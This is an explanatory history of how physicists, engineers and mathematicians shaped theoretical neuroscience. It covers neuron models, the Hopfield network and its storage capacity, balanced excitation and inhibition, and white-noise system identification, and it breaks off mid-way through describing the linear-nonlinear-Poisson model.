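# How physicists, engineers and mathematicians built computational and theoretical neuroscience

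## Brain theory before the 1980s

Theoretical neuroscience is brain research done with equations and computer simulations. Theorists start with measurements of the nervous system, usually made by other people, write a mathematical description of the cells or circuits involved, and work out what follows if the description is right. The textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (Dayan and Abbott, 2000) sorts models by the question they answer. Descriptive models summarise what neurons do, mechanistic models use known anatomy and physiology to explain how they do it, and interpretive models address why a nervous system would work that way.

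Until the early 1980s, very few people worked on brain theory for a living. Then physicists who had studied disordered magnets, engineers trained in signal processing, and mathematicians entered the field. They found a science with good measurements and a small stock of older theory, some of which they later rediscovered. By 2008, theory had a place in nearly every major neuroscience department and meeting (Abbott, *Theoretical Neuroscience Rising*, 2008).

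### Neurons, spikes and tuning curves

A neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along a single fibre called the axon. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 70 millivolts lower than outside. Inputs raise or lower this voltage, and if it rises past a threshold the cell produces a spike (also called an action potential), a pulse of roughly 100 millivolts that lasts about a millisecond. Spikes travel the length of the axon without fading, whereas smaller voltage changes die away within a millimetre or so. Edgar Adrian established in 1928 that spikes come in one size, as Winlow (2024) recounts in *90th anniversary of the 1932 Sherrington and Adrian Nobel prize*. A stronger stimulus therefore cannot produce a bigger spike, only more spikes or differently timed ones.

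The axon ends at synapses, the contacts with other cells. An arriving spike releases a chemical there, which either excites the receiving cell by raising its voltage or inhibits it, typically by lowering its voltage. Theorists usually reduce this chemistry to one number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. A typical neuron in the cerebral cortex receives thousands of synapses, and a Purkinje cell in the cerebellum receives more than 100,000.

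The simplest measure of a neuron's activity is its firing rate. Thirty spikes in half a second make a rate of 60 per second, or 60 Hz. The same stimulus seldom produces the same spikes twice, so experimentalists repeat it and average. If they then vary the stimulus and plot the average rate against it, they get a tuning curve. Dayan and Abbott give the example of a neuron in a cat's primary visual cortex that responds to a bar of light. Its rate depends on the angle s of the bar:

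f(s) = A × exp( −(s − s₀)² / 2σ² )

Here s₀ is the neuron's preferred angle, A is the firing rate at that angle (about 52 Hz) and σ sets the width of the curve (about 15 degrees). When the bar is tilted 15 degrees away from the preferred angle, the rate falls to about 31 Hz, and at 30 degrees it is below 7 Hz. Neurons that control movement also have tuning curves. One cell in a monkey's motor cortex fired at about 10 to 55 Hz, depending on the direction in which the animal reached. These curves are descriptive models in the textbook's sense, because they summarize a large set of recordings with three numbers but don't explain how the cell acquired its preference.

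### Writing a circuit as equations

For an explanation one needs a mechanism, and the simplest mechanistic model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell membrane as a capacitor that slowly leaks charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R I

V is the voltage, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current and R the resistance of the membrane. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest, the second pushes it away, and τ sets how quickly either happens. *A surrogate gradient spiking baseline for speech command recognition* puts τ at about 10 milliseconds. The equation never produces a spike, so the modeller adds a rule that records a spike and resets V to a lower value when V reaches the threshold. This is in a sense cheating, but Abbott (1999), *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)*, defends it on the grounds that spikes are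 so fast and so stereotyped that leaving them out loses little when studying how a cell adds up its inputs.

For whole circuits theorists often drop individual spikes and follow only the firing rate r of each neuron:

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + F( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + Iᵢ )

The rate of neuron i gradually moves towards a value that depends on its total input. That input is the sum of the other neurons' rates, each multiplied by the weight wᵢⱼ of the synapse from neuron j to neuron i, plus any input from outside the circuit. The function F converts input into firing rate. It usually flattens at both ends, because a rate cannot fall below zero or rise without limit. Each neuron has its own equation, and the table of weights describes how the neurons are connected.

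Neuroscientists had models long before they had equations like these, but most were what Abbott calls word models. He argues that equations force a model to be "precise, complete, and self-consistent" and let a theorist work out everything it implies. He adds that the concluding sections of older papers contain many word models that sound reasonable but prove unworkable when expressed as equations.

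A simple example shows the difference. "The neurons in a group excite one another, so their activity outlasts the stimulus" sounds like an explanation of short-term memory. If one group excites itself with weight w, F is linear, and there is no outside input, the circuit equation becomes τ dr/dt = −(1 − w) r, so activity decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). With τ at 10 milliseconds and w at 0.9, the memory fades in about a tenth of a second. For the memory to last ten seconds, w must be 0.999. At 0.998 it lasts half as long, at 1 it never fades, and above 1 the activity grows without limit. The verbal explanation is not false, but it omits the hard problem of how a real circuit could hold its weights so close to one exact value. The same problem returns in later theories of direction and position.

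Abbott concedes that a self-consistent model can still be wrong, and claims only that an inconsistent one must be. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland, three of the young field's promoters, gave a sharper warning in their 1989 encyclopedia entry, *Computational Neuroscience*. They called simplified models "dangerously seductive", because a model can become an end in itself and lose touch with nature. They also warned that it is all too easy to make a complicated model fit a small set of data, and that a model faithful in every detail would be about as hard to understand as the brain.

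### The theorists who were already there

Most lists of early theory begin with Louis Lapicque, a French physiologist who in 1907 published a study of how strong and how long a current must be to excite a frog's nerve. He made pulses of a few milliseconds by firing a bullet that closed the circuit at one wire and broke it at the next. He compared his results with the behaviour of a leaky capacitor, but his curve did not fit the data very well. Lapicque probably did not invent the whole integrate-and-fire model, including its threshold and reset, although Abbott (1999) credits him with it and many papers repeat the claim. Brunel and van Rossum, who published a translation of the study with their article *Lapicque's 1907 paper* (2007), point out that he offered no hypothesis about how spikes arise or how the membrane resets afterwards. They argue that his contribution was to express the time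 constant of a nerve through the resistance and capacitance of its membrane. Richard Stein, Bruce Knight and others defined and analysed the model in the 1960s, and its name seems to have first appeared in print in 1972.

The great success of the period came in 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike after their own experiments on the giant axon of the squid. The equations suggested that the membrane contained channels, which were still hypothetical. Sejnowski and colleagues date the confirmation of these channels to 1976, when Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann could record from single channels.

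Wilfrid Rall, who had trained in physics, had a much harder time getting his theory accepted than Hodgkin and Huxley, who were experimentalists with a gift for theory. Before Rall, modellers and experimentalists treated a neuron as a single point with a single voltage. He applied cable theory, the mathematics of current that leaks away as it runs along a wire, and showed that the dendrites strongly affect what a neuron does with its inputs. Physiologists therefore had to reinterpret recordings they had made in the cell body, and Rall spent almost a decade in conflict with one of the most eminent of them, John Eccles, who received a Nobel Prize during that time. In *Why Are Computational Neuroscience and Systems Biology So Separate?*, De Schutter (2008) describes this conflict and adds that Rall had trouble getting his early work published and that his main ideas became commonplace only in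 the early 1970s. De Schutter builds models in Rall's tradition and is not a neutral source, but the delay is striking for ideas that are now part of the core curriculum.

A second line of work began with networks instead of single cells. In 1942, in Chicago, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch met Walter Pitts, a 17-year-old mathematical prodigy who had joined Nicolas Rashevsky's group in mathematical biology. Their 1943 paper treated neurons as on-off switches and showed that networks of them can carry out logic. For example, a cell that fires when input a is active and input b is silent computes "a and not b". Jack Cowan argues in his historical sketch *Neural networks* that the paper established formal models of brain mechanisms as legitimate, whether or not they were accurate.

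Cowan was one of the first people to spend a whole career on such models. In 1962, as a graduate student at MIT, he asked McCulloch, Pitts and the mathematician Norbert Wiener which mathematics would suit the brain best. According to *Stochastic Network Models in Neuroscience* (Bressloff, Ermentrout and colleagues, 2016), McCulloch said logic, Pitts said differential equations, and Wiener said path integrals, a technique for random processes. Cowan chose differential equations. He noticed that excitatory and inhibitory neurons resemble prey and predators, and borrowed from the equations ecologists use for those. In the early versions, activity could never settle into a stable state. Hugh Wilson and Cowan fixed this in the early 1970s by making the response level off at high input, the flattening of F described above. Their network could then have attractors, patterns of activity to which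 it returns after a small disturbance. The Wilson–Cowan equations are still used in models of the whole brain, for instance in *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit*.

In Japan, the engineer Shun'ichi Amari published a learning method for layered networks in 1967 and a model of associative memory, in which a partial or related cue recalls a stored pattern, in 1972. John Hopfield published his better-known memory network ten years later. In *History and Development of AI, Future Society and Civilization*, Amari (2025) calls the two models identical, except that his could also recall sequences. He credits Hopfield with analysing how much such a network can store, and says that Kaoru Nakano, also from Japan, had a model before either of them. Amari is claiming priority for his own work, but the publication dates support him. He also recalls that Japanese research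 budgets in the 1960s and 1970s were too small to cut, so theorists in Japan kept working on neural networks when enthusiasm for them collapsed in the West.

The mathematician Stephen Grossberg worked on networks that learn continuously, and by 1982 he had described how new memories tend to overwrite old ones, a problem that much of the later work on memory networks did not address. In a book published the same year, David Marr separated three questions about any brain function, such as judging depth from the images in two eyes. He asked what problem the system solves, what step-by-step procedure it uses, and what physical machinery carries out that procedure. Sejnowski and colleagues found the scheme useful but thought its three levels were less independent in a brain than in a programmable computer, where any procedure can run on any machine.

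This list is short because few people worked on brain theory at the time. Abbott remembers a few gifted experimentalists and a few dedicated theorists "sparsely scattered around the world", and names four of the theorists: Cowan, Grossberg, John Rinzel and Terry Sejnowski. *The Settlers*, an online history of nerve simulation, says the numbers rose only in the late 1970s and 1980s. The two accounts agree, though both are recollections rather than headcounts.

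### Computational or theoretical?

The field is called both computational neuroscience and theoretical neuroscience, and nobody has managed to keep the two names distinct. "Computational neuroscience" came into use in the second half of the 1980s, and De Schutter finds that it has two meanings. Some researchers use it for the study of how the brain computes, which may involve little simulation. Others use it for the use of computational methods to study nervous systems at any level of detail. The two groups form partly separate communities, each with its own annual meeting, and sometimes argue heatedly about the definition.

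Sources disagree about how "theoretical neuroscience" relates to "computational neuroscience". In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the theorist Romain Brette calls the theoretical field somewhat broader, while *What are neuroinformatics and computational neuroscience?* treats it as part of the computational one. Britt Lab's *New Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast* (2023) says many people use "theoretical" as a fancier synonym for "computational", and objects that computation and theory are different things. The objection is fair, but the terms are commonly used as synonyms. Even Dayan and Abbott's *Theoretical Neuroscience* says in its preface that it will introduce the basic tools of computational neuroscience. The distinction between theorists, who work mainly with equations and simulations and do not collect the data, and experimentalists, who record from, image or manipulate nervous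 systems, matters more for the history of the field.

### Three arrivals

Physicists entered the field most suddenly. Hopfield's network appeared in 1982, and three years later Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky showed that it could be solved with the mathematics of spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact with random signs and strengths. Abbott says the beauty of that calculation drew in a large group of physicists. Engineers and mathematicians have no similar starting date because some of them had been at work for decades. The labels "physicist", "engineer" and "mathematician" also describe the methods better than the people, since physicists did much of the later work with the engineers' tools.

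| Date | Tradition | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Mathematics | Pitts and McCulloch publish their logical model of neurons |
| 1962 | Mathematics | Cowan asks which mathematics suits the brain, and chooses differential equations |
| 1967–1972 | Engineering | Amari publishes his learning method and his memory model |
| Early 1970s | Mathematics | Wilson and Cowan publish their equations for excitatory and inhibitory populations |
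| 1982 | Physics | Hopfield publishes his memory network |
| 1985 | Physics | Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky analyse it with spin-glass methods |
| 1980s | Mathematics | More mathematicians take up rhythms and small circuits, among them Nancy Kopell and Bard Ermentrout |
| Late 1980s–1990s | Engineering | Filters and information theory become common tools for studying what spikes convey |

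## How the Hopfield network brought statistical physicists to the study of memory

By the end of the 1960s John Hopfield, a solid-state physicist, felt he had run out of problems in his field that suited his talents. He wanted "a PROBLEM, not a problem", as Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts, and after some work in biochemistry he settled on how mind emerges from brain. Associative memory was the part he could attack, as when the first line of a song brings back the rest. People can recall an item from a piece of it, even if they get the piece slightly wrong, whereas a conventional computer finds an item by its address and retrieves the wrong one if the address is slightly off.

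Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network model of memory. He defended its crude neurons by comparing them to atoms in a sound wave. Sound needs collisions between atoms, but almost any reasonable force law between them will produce it. Hopfield hoped that memory in a large network would depend just as little on the details of the neurons, and much of the later argument about his model was over whether he was right.

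### Neurons, weights and energy

The network has N neurons, and each receives input from all the others. A neuron has only two states. Hopfield wrote them as 1 (firing at the maximum rate) and 0 (silent), but the algebra is simpler with +1 and −1, which most later theorists use. At random moments, independently of the rest, neuron i adds up its inputs and takes the sign of the total:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ, then sᵢ = +1 if hᵢ > 0 and sᵢ = −1 if hᵢ < 0

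Here sⱼ is the state of neuron j, and wᵢⱼ is again the weight from j to i. If the total is zero, the neuron keeps its current state. Hopfield chose random timing because he saw no evidence that the brain has a clock to synchronize its neurons.

A memory is a pattern, that is, a list of N states. Write ξᵢ(μ) for the state of neuron i in pattern μ. To store P patterns, Hopfield set the weights to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ(μ) ξⱼ(μ), summed over all P patterns, with wᵢᵢ = 0

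Each pattern thus raises the weight between two neurons that have the same state in it and lowers the weight between two that have different states. This is a version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together. The change at a synapse depends only on the two neurons it joins, and each pattern needs to be presented only once. The rule also makes the weights symmetric, which means that wᵢⱼ equals wⱼᵢ.

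Symmetry matters because it allows one to define an energy for every state of the network:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

This has nothing to do with the energy that a brain consumes. It is a score, low when neurons joined by positive weights agree and neurons joined by negative weights disagree. Suppose that neuron k changes its state by Δsₖ. Only the terms containing sₖ change. Each pair of neurons appears twice in the sum, and with symmetric weights the two terms are equal, which cancels the factor ½. So

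ΔE = −hₖ Δsₖ

A neuron changes only towards the sign of its input, so hₖ and Δsₖ have the same sign and the energy falls with each change. The network has a finite number of states, so the energy cannot fall for ever, and the changes must stop at a state, called an attractor, in which every neuron matches the sign of its input. Physicists picture the energy as a hilly landscape, with memories at the bottom of the valleys and the cue as a starting point on a slope. If wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ differ, the proof fails, and the network may cycle or wander without settling.

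### Recall by hand

Eight neurons and two patterns are enough to show how the rule works. The weights in this table omit the factor 1/N, which does not affect any sign.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Weight onto neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
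| Cue | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

The cue is pattern A with neuron 1 wrong. When neuron 1 updates, it receives 2 × (+1) from neuron 2, and (−2) × (−1) from each of neurons 7 and 8. The total is 6, so neuron 1 switches to +, completing pattern A. The energy drops from −12 to −24. The other seven neurons already have the same sign as their total input, so the order of updating makes no difference.

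If the network starts with neurons 1 and 2 both wrong, it is two neurons away from pattern A and also two away from the mirror image of pattern B, in which every sign is reversed. Mirror images are attractors too, because reversing every sign leaves the energy unchanged. The network ends in pattern A if neuron 1 updates first and in the mirror image of B if neuron 7 does.

Hopfield saw the same behaviour in his simulations, which were small by later standards. In a network of 30 neurons storing five patterns, a cue with up to five wrong neurons led to the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. From random starting states, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

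### How many patterns fit

Patterns interfere because they share the same synapses. Put the network in pattern 1 and work out the input to neuron i:

hᵢ ≈ ξᵢ(1) + (1/N) Σ ξᵢ(μ) ξⱼ(μ) ξⱼ(1), summed over the other patterns μ and the other neurons j

The first term is the correct answer. If the patterns are random, the second is a sum of about N × P random signs, divided by N. Random signs mostly cancel, and a sum of NP of them typically has a size of √(NP), so the interference has a typical size of √(P/N). Neuron i goes wrong when the interference opposes the correct answer and is larger than 1. Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning About Learning*, give the probability as

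½ [1 − erf(√(N/2P))]

where erf is a standard function for areas under the bell curve. For 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns this comes to about 0.08%, or roughly one wrong neuron per pattern. With 200 patterns it is about 13 wrong neurons.

The capacity therefore depends on how many errors one accepts. When P is much smaller than N, the probability that a given neuron is wrong shrinks roughly as exp(−N/2P). A pattern of N neurons will usually be free of errors if N × exp(−N/2P) is below 1, which limits P to N/(2 ln N), or 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Getting every neuron right in every pattern involves nearly N² chances of an error, which halves the limit to N/(4 ln N), or 36 patterns. Kleinfeld (2024) quotes this stricter limit in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*. As a share of N, both limits shrink as the network grows. The stricter one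 falls from 3.6% at a thousand neurons to 1.8% at a million.

In Hopfield's simulations, a network of 100 neurons almost always recalled five stored patterns perfectly. With 15 patterns, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different. Hopfield concluded that a network of N neurons can hold about 0.15N patterns.

### The 1985 solution

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, explained why both answers were right. The interference calculation covers only the first round of updates. A neuron that goes wrong then sends wrong signals to all the others, which may cause more errors. With 1,000 neurons and 138 patterns, the first-round formula predicts three or four wrong neurons, but the network settles with about 15. Calculating where it settles requires treating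 all the neurons at once, which physicists had learned to do for spin glasses.

The three physicists wanted the behaviour of a typical network, so they had to average over every possible choice of random patterns. In statistical physics, a system's properties follow from the logarithm of Z, a sum over all the states the system can be in. Averaging this logarithm directly is very hard, but averaging Z² or Z³ is manageable. Z² describes two copies of the network with the same weights, Z³ describes three, and these copies are the "replicas" of the replica method. When n is small, (Zⁿ − 1)/n is close to the logarithm of Z. Physicists therefore find a formula for the average of Zⁿ when n is a whole number, and then let n shrink to zero. Nobody had proved that this last step was valid, and the method gave sensible answers for spin glasses only after Giorgio Parisi repaired it.

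For the Hopfield network the calculation ends in a few equations that anyone can solve on a computer. The main one, for a network without noise, is

m = erf( m / √(2αr) )

Here α is P/N, and m measures how well the final state matches the stored pattern, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). A second equation determines the factor r, which measures how much errors amplify the interference. Setting r and the m on the right-hand side to 1 recovers the first-round estimate. At the limit of capacity, r is about 1.5.

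When α is below 0.138, the equations have a solution with m close to 1, so the network has an attractor very near each stored pattern. Above 0.138 the only solution is m = 0. As α crosses this limit, the network goes abruptly from getting about 1.5% of neurons wrong to losing all its patterns. For 1,000 neurons the limit is about 138 patterns, although the result is exact only for infinitely large networks. The limit is close to Hopfield's 0.15N, but the two figures are not quite comparable because Hopfield simulated neurons with states 0 and 1. By his own estimate, these store half as much at a given accuracy as neurons with states +1 and −1.

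The solution also shows that when the network stores fewer than 0.051N patterns, they lie in the deepest valleys of the landscape. Between 0.051N and 0.138N, there are deeper valleys that resemble none of the patterns, but recall still works because the barriers around the stored patterns grow with the size of the network. When the network holds few patterns, there are also valleys that correspond to mixtures of several patterns. A little randomness in the updating helps by removing these valleys while leaving the stored patterns stable.

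Amit and colleagues assumed that all the replicas were interchangeable. This cannot be exactly right, because without noise it leads to a negative entropy, which is impossible since entropy counts states. The entropy was only very slightly negative, about a hundredth of the value in the standard spin-glass model, and they expected the true storage limit to be at most slightly above 0.138.

The sudden collapse is a weakness in a model of memory, since people do not forget everything when they learn one more fact. Hopfield had already suggested a remedy, which was to limit each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and discard any change that would take it outside that range. New patterns then gradually erase old ones, and the network keeps only the recent ones. This remedy uses the overwriting that Grossberg had described to avoid overload.

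### Gardner's bound

Hopfield's rule for setting the weights is simple but far from optimal. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist in Edinburgh, asked how much a network could store with the best possible weights. The usual calculation fixes the weights and lets the states of the neurons vary. Gardner instead fixed the patterns, let the weights vary, and calculated what fraction of all possible sets of weights would make every pattern stable. This fraction shrinks as the number of patterns rises and reaches zero at the network's capacity.

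For random patterns, the volume of weights that store them all reaches zero at 2N patterns. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore have up to 2,000 stable patterns, more than 14 times what Hopfield's rule allows. Each neuron has about N incoming weights, and each pattern requires the neuron's total input to have the right sign. N weights can meet about 2N random requirements of this kind. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, reports the same figure, whereas Kleinfeld's retrospective gives half that, one memory per neuron. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived Gardner's results again without replicas, so they do not depend on the doubtful step of letting the number of replicas go to zero.

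The bound is a maximum and a poor guide to useful capacity. At 2N patterns, some inputs barely have the right sign, so even a small error in the cue can spoil recall. Requiring a safety margin lowers the capacity. Sompolinsky also doubted that brains learn by the known methods for finding such weights, because these methods need all the patterns at once or many rounds of repetition. Hebb's rule can store a pattern after a single presentation, although its capacity is much lower.

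### Why physicists came

Spin glasses are alloys such as iron dissolved in gold. They fascinated theorists because their atoms pull one another in conflicting directions, and no arrangement satisfies them all. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model in which every atom interacts with every other. Working out its behaviour took years and required new mathematics. Hopfield's network has almost the same equations, so physicists already had the tools to analyse it when his paper appeared.

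Amari had published his memory model in 1972, and William Little had pointed out the analogy between neural networks and magnets in 1974, but the resemblance alone had not been enough to bring physicists to the field. Hopfield added the energy function, which tied the network to statistical mechanics. He also reversed the usual approach in physics, which is to start from the interactions and look for the low-energy states. Hopfield started from the states he wanted and looked for interactions that would produce them. Sompolinsky names this reversal as part of the appeal in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024). In the same article Eytan Domany, another physicist who joined the field, calls physicists "versatile, curious, and arrogant", the last "in a positive way".

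Abbott, who also came from physics, writes that the newcomers arrived with "high confidence-to-knowledge ratios". He hopes these ratios have since fallen, mostly because the knowledge has grown. He was joking, but the physicists' choice of problem did have a real weakness. They took up the Hopfield model partly because they could solve it, and the features that made it solvable, symmetric weights and identical neurons, are the ones least like a brain.

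Hopfield did not think theory was enough, and in the early 1980s he persuaded Bell Laboratories to hire experimental neuroscientists. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, had added noise and extra "hidden" neurons to Hopfield's network and found a way for it to learn the statistics of its examples. They called the result a Boltzmann machine. Some people complained that the prize rewarded AI rather than physics. The committee cited inventions that enable machine learning, so the award doesn't settle whether brains store memories as Hopfield proposed. Kleinfeld, a physicist who knew Hopfield at Bell Laboratories and later worked in neuroscience, says neuroscientists' appreciation of the model was "less than universal".

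### Objections from biology

Sompolinsky set out most of the objections himself in 1988, and conceded that the impact of neural network research on neuroscience had so far been marginal. Francis Crick soon argued against such models from outside the field. Theorists had an answer to each objection, but some answers were much better than others.

Many neurobiologists doubted that anything learned from on-off switches would carry over to real neurons, which respond gradually to their input. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, replaced the switches with neurons that have smooth response curves and used a differential equation to describe how they change over time. He found a new energy function that always falls, and showed that if the curves are steep, the attractors match those of the original network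 one for one. With shallower curves some attractors disappear, but the rest still correspond to attractors of the original network. Hopfield claimed only to have removed an obstacle, and said it was still uncertain whether his new neurons were close enough to real ones.

Symmetric weights were harder to defend, because when one neuron in the cortex contacts another, there is often no connection back. In 1982 Hopfield had tried deleting one of the two connections in every pair. Errors became more common, but the network still had stable states near its memories, and in 1984 he argued that approximate symmetry was enough. His networks, though, had at most 100 neurons. According to Sompolinsky, later calculations showed that large networks with random asymmetry never settle down, even without noise. If the asymmetry is weak enough, the activity fluctuates chaotically but stays close to one memory,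 so averaging it over time recovers the memory. Some asymmetric weights, including those that Gardner's approach produces, do allow stable memories.

In Hopfield's network every neuron excites some neurons and inhibits others, whereas a cortical neuron generally does one or the other. Experimenters had also observed Hebb's rule only in excitatory synapses. Sompolinsky responded with a circuit that has separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. The excitatory neurons store the memories in the synapses among themselves, and the inhibitory neurons, whose synapses are fixed, damp the whole circuit's activity. This matches the known layout of the cortex much better, though for some parameter values the circuit oscillates instead of settling.

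The firing rates were wrong as well. Random patterns have half the neurons active, and in the cortex the share is usually far smaller. Here the realistic version turned out to be the better memory. David Willshaw had proposed a network for sparse patterns, in which only a small fraction f of the neurons is active, as early as 1969. Each excitatory synapse is either on or off, and it is on if the two neurons are active together in at least one pattern. Uniform inhibition silences every neuron except those with the strongest input. Sompolinsky gives the capacity as

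P < ln(N f / ln N) / f²

For 1,000 neurons with 20 active in each pattern, this allows more than 2,600 patterns. Each such pattern holds about 140 bits of information instead of 1,000, so the total information stored increases less than the number of patterns. Treves and Rolls (1991) later recalculated the capacity for neurons with graded responses, incomplete connections and realistic distributions of firing rates.

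All these replies show that a more realistic network could still work as a memory. To find out whether the brain contains such a network, Amit turned to recordings from Yasushi Miyashita's group in Japan. The group trained monkeys to remember a picture over a delay of several seconds. Some neurons in the temporal lobe kept firing during the delay, with nothing on the screen, and which neurons kept firing depended on the picture. A network that has settled into an attractor should behave this way. In *The Hebbian Paradigm Reintegrated*, Amit (1995) presented such persistent activity as the brain's internal representation of a stimulus.

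Another detail in the recordings supported him. The monkeys had learned the pictures in a fixed order, and pictures close together in that order came to evoke similar activity during the delay. Amit and other theorists found the same effect in an attractor network. Its weights linked only consecutive pictures, yet the similarity extended over several places in the sequence. The recordings came first, so this was not a prediction, but nobody had built the wider similarity into the model.

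The journal published Amit's article with commentaries. In one of them, *Attractors – don't get sucked in* (1995), Peter Milner objected that every immediate memory is unique. An attractor has to be in the weights before the network can settle into it, so it is hard to see how one could hold something a person has never encountered before. Amit's best evidence came from Miyashita's monkeys, which knew their pictures well from training. It therefore supports attractors for familiar things but leaves open how the brain briefly holds new ones.

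Researchers have since applied the model well beyond memory. Theorists joined attractors into continuous rings and lines to represent directions and positions, and *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) lists uses as far from memory as explaining how cells keep their identity. *From the Statistical Physics of Disordered Systems to Neuroscience* (Brunel, Monasson and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on these methods, includes the statistics of synaptic connections in the cortex among the problems studied later.

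### Balanced excitation and inhibition

In his 1988 article, Sompolinsky mentioned one mismatch between the model and the brain that he could not explain. Neurons in the cortex fire at low rates and very irregularly, even while an animal holds something in memory, which is hard to reconcile with a network that settles into a stable state. In the early 1990s, William Softky and Christof Koch pointed out that the irregularity is puzzling even in a single neuron, because adding up thousands of independent inputs should average out their randomness.

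A neuron with 1,000 excitatory inputs, each active a tenth of the time, has on average 100 active inputs at any moment, and the number typically varies by only about 9 or 10 either way. The neuron therefore receives almost constant excitation and should fire at nearly regular intervals. The constant excitation also makes the signal hard to detect. As Abbott points out, the average input carries no information about which stimulus is present, because only the variations around it differ from one event to another. With N inputs, the average grows in proportion to N and the variations only as √N, so for 10,000 inputs the useful part is about 1% of the total.

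If the neuron also receives 1,000 inhibitory inputs of the same strength and activity, the average excitation and inhibition cancel. The total input still fluctuates around zero, typically by about 13, because excitatory and inhibitory spikes do not arrive in matched pairs. If the threshold is somewhat above zero, the neuron fires only when excitation happens to exceed inhibition by enough to reach it, so its spikes are rare and irregular.

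In this example the balance is there by design. Carl van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky showed in 1996 that it can also arise without careful tuning. They kept the two-state neurons and the method of solving for an infinitely large network, but gave up symmetry and used separate excitatory and inhibitory populations with random, sparse connections. When excitation exceeds inhibition in such a network, the inhibitory neurons also receive more input and reduce the activity, which restores the balance. The average firing rate stays steady, but each neuron fires irregularly because the network's dynamics are chaotic, even though the equations contain no source of noise.

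In 1982 Hopfield had looked for a network that would implement an idea about memory. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky instead set out to explain something experimentalists had measured but could not account for. Abbott says balanced networks have provided reasonable models of the background activity that most circuits show even without a stimulus, and thinks the cortex probably works in this balanced way.

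## How engineers used filters and information theory to measure the neural code

Engineers who turned to the brain usually began with one neuron and an electrode, unlike Hopfield. They treated the neuron as a device with unknown wiring, so they fed it a signal, recorded the output and looked for a formula linking the two. In *Nonlinear Dynamic Transfer Functions for Certain Retinal Neuronal Systems*, Marmarelis (1972) treated the system as a black box and tried to find what it does, which he called a more primitive task than finding how it does it.

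### Noise as a test signal

A device is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone. Engineers can characterize such a device by testing it with sine waves of different frequencies. Neurons are not linear, if only because they have a threshold. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener began work on a more general method that tests a device with white noise, a signal that jumps at random from moment to moment. A long enough stretch of noise contains a close copy of almost any short waveform, so the experimenter in effect tests almost every short input.

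Egbert de Boer and Paul Kuyper applied noise to hearing in 1968. They played it to an animal while recording from a fibre of the auditory nerve, cut out the piece of sound that came just before each spike, and averaged the pieces. Whatever has no effect on the fibre differs at random from piece to piece and averages away, and what remains is the waveform that tends to make the fibre fire. Researchers now call the method reverse correlation and its result the spike-triggered average:

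a = Σ sₜ fₜ / Σ fₜ, summed over all time bins t

Here fₜ is the number of spikes in bin t, and sₜ is the list of stimulus values just before it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lab project 1*, the average for fibres tuned below about 4,000 Hz looks like the response of a filter that passes a narrow band of frequencies. At higher frequencies, the spikes no longer keep time with single cycles of the sound, so the waveform cancels out in the average.

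Marmarelis took the noise method to the catfish retina, with Ken-Ichi Naka supplying the experimental skill, and the two published in *Science* in 1972. Wiener had described a nonlinear device by a series of terms:

y(t) = h₀ + ∫ h₁(τ) x(t−τ) dτ + ∫∫ h₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂) dτ₁ dτ₂ + …

The input is x and the output is y. The function h₁ is an ordinary linear filter, and h₂ measures how two moments of the input interact. If one flashes a light twice and subtracts the responses to each flash alone, the remainder comes from h₂. Marmarelis found Wiener's method for measuring these functions impractical and used a later one based on correlations. The receptors and the horizontal cells behind them were nearly linear for small signals. The ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, were nonlinear because they responded to changes in one direction but not the other.

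The weakness of Wiener's series is that it needs so much data. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives the example of a colour display with 256 pixels and a neuron whose memory spans 15 frames, which makes 11,520 stimulus values. The linear filter has one number for each value, but h₂ has one for each pair of values, or more than 66 million. That is too many to estimate from an hour of spikes, and too many to interpret.

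### The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model

Most researchers therefore settled for a model with a single filter and a simple nonlinearity. It turns a stimulus into spikes in three steps:

1. Linear: multiply each recent stimulus value by a weight and add up the results, g = w · s. The weights w are the neuron's filter.
2. Nonlinear: convert g into an expected number of spikes, r = N(g). The curve N can include a threshold and a maximum rate.
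3. Poisson: draw the actual number of spikes at random, so that n spikes occur with probability rⁿ e⁻ʳ / n!. Earlier spikes have no influence.

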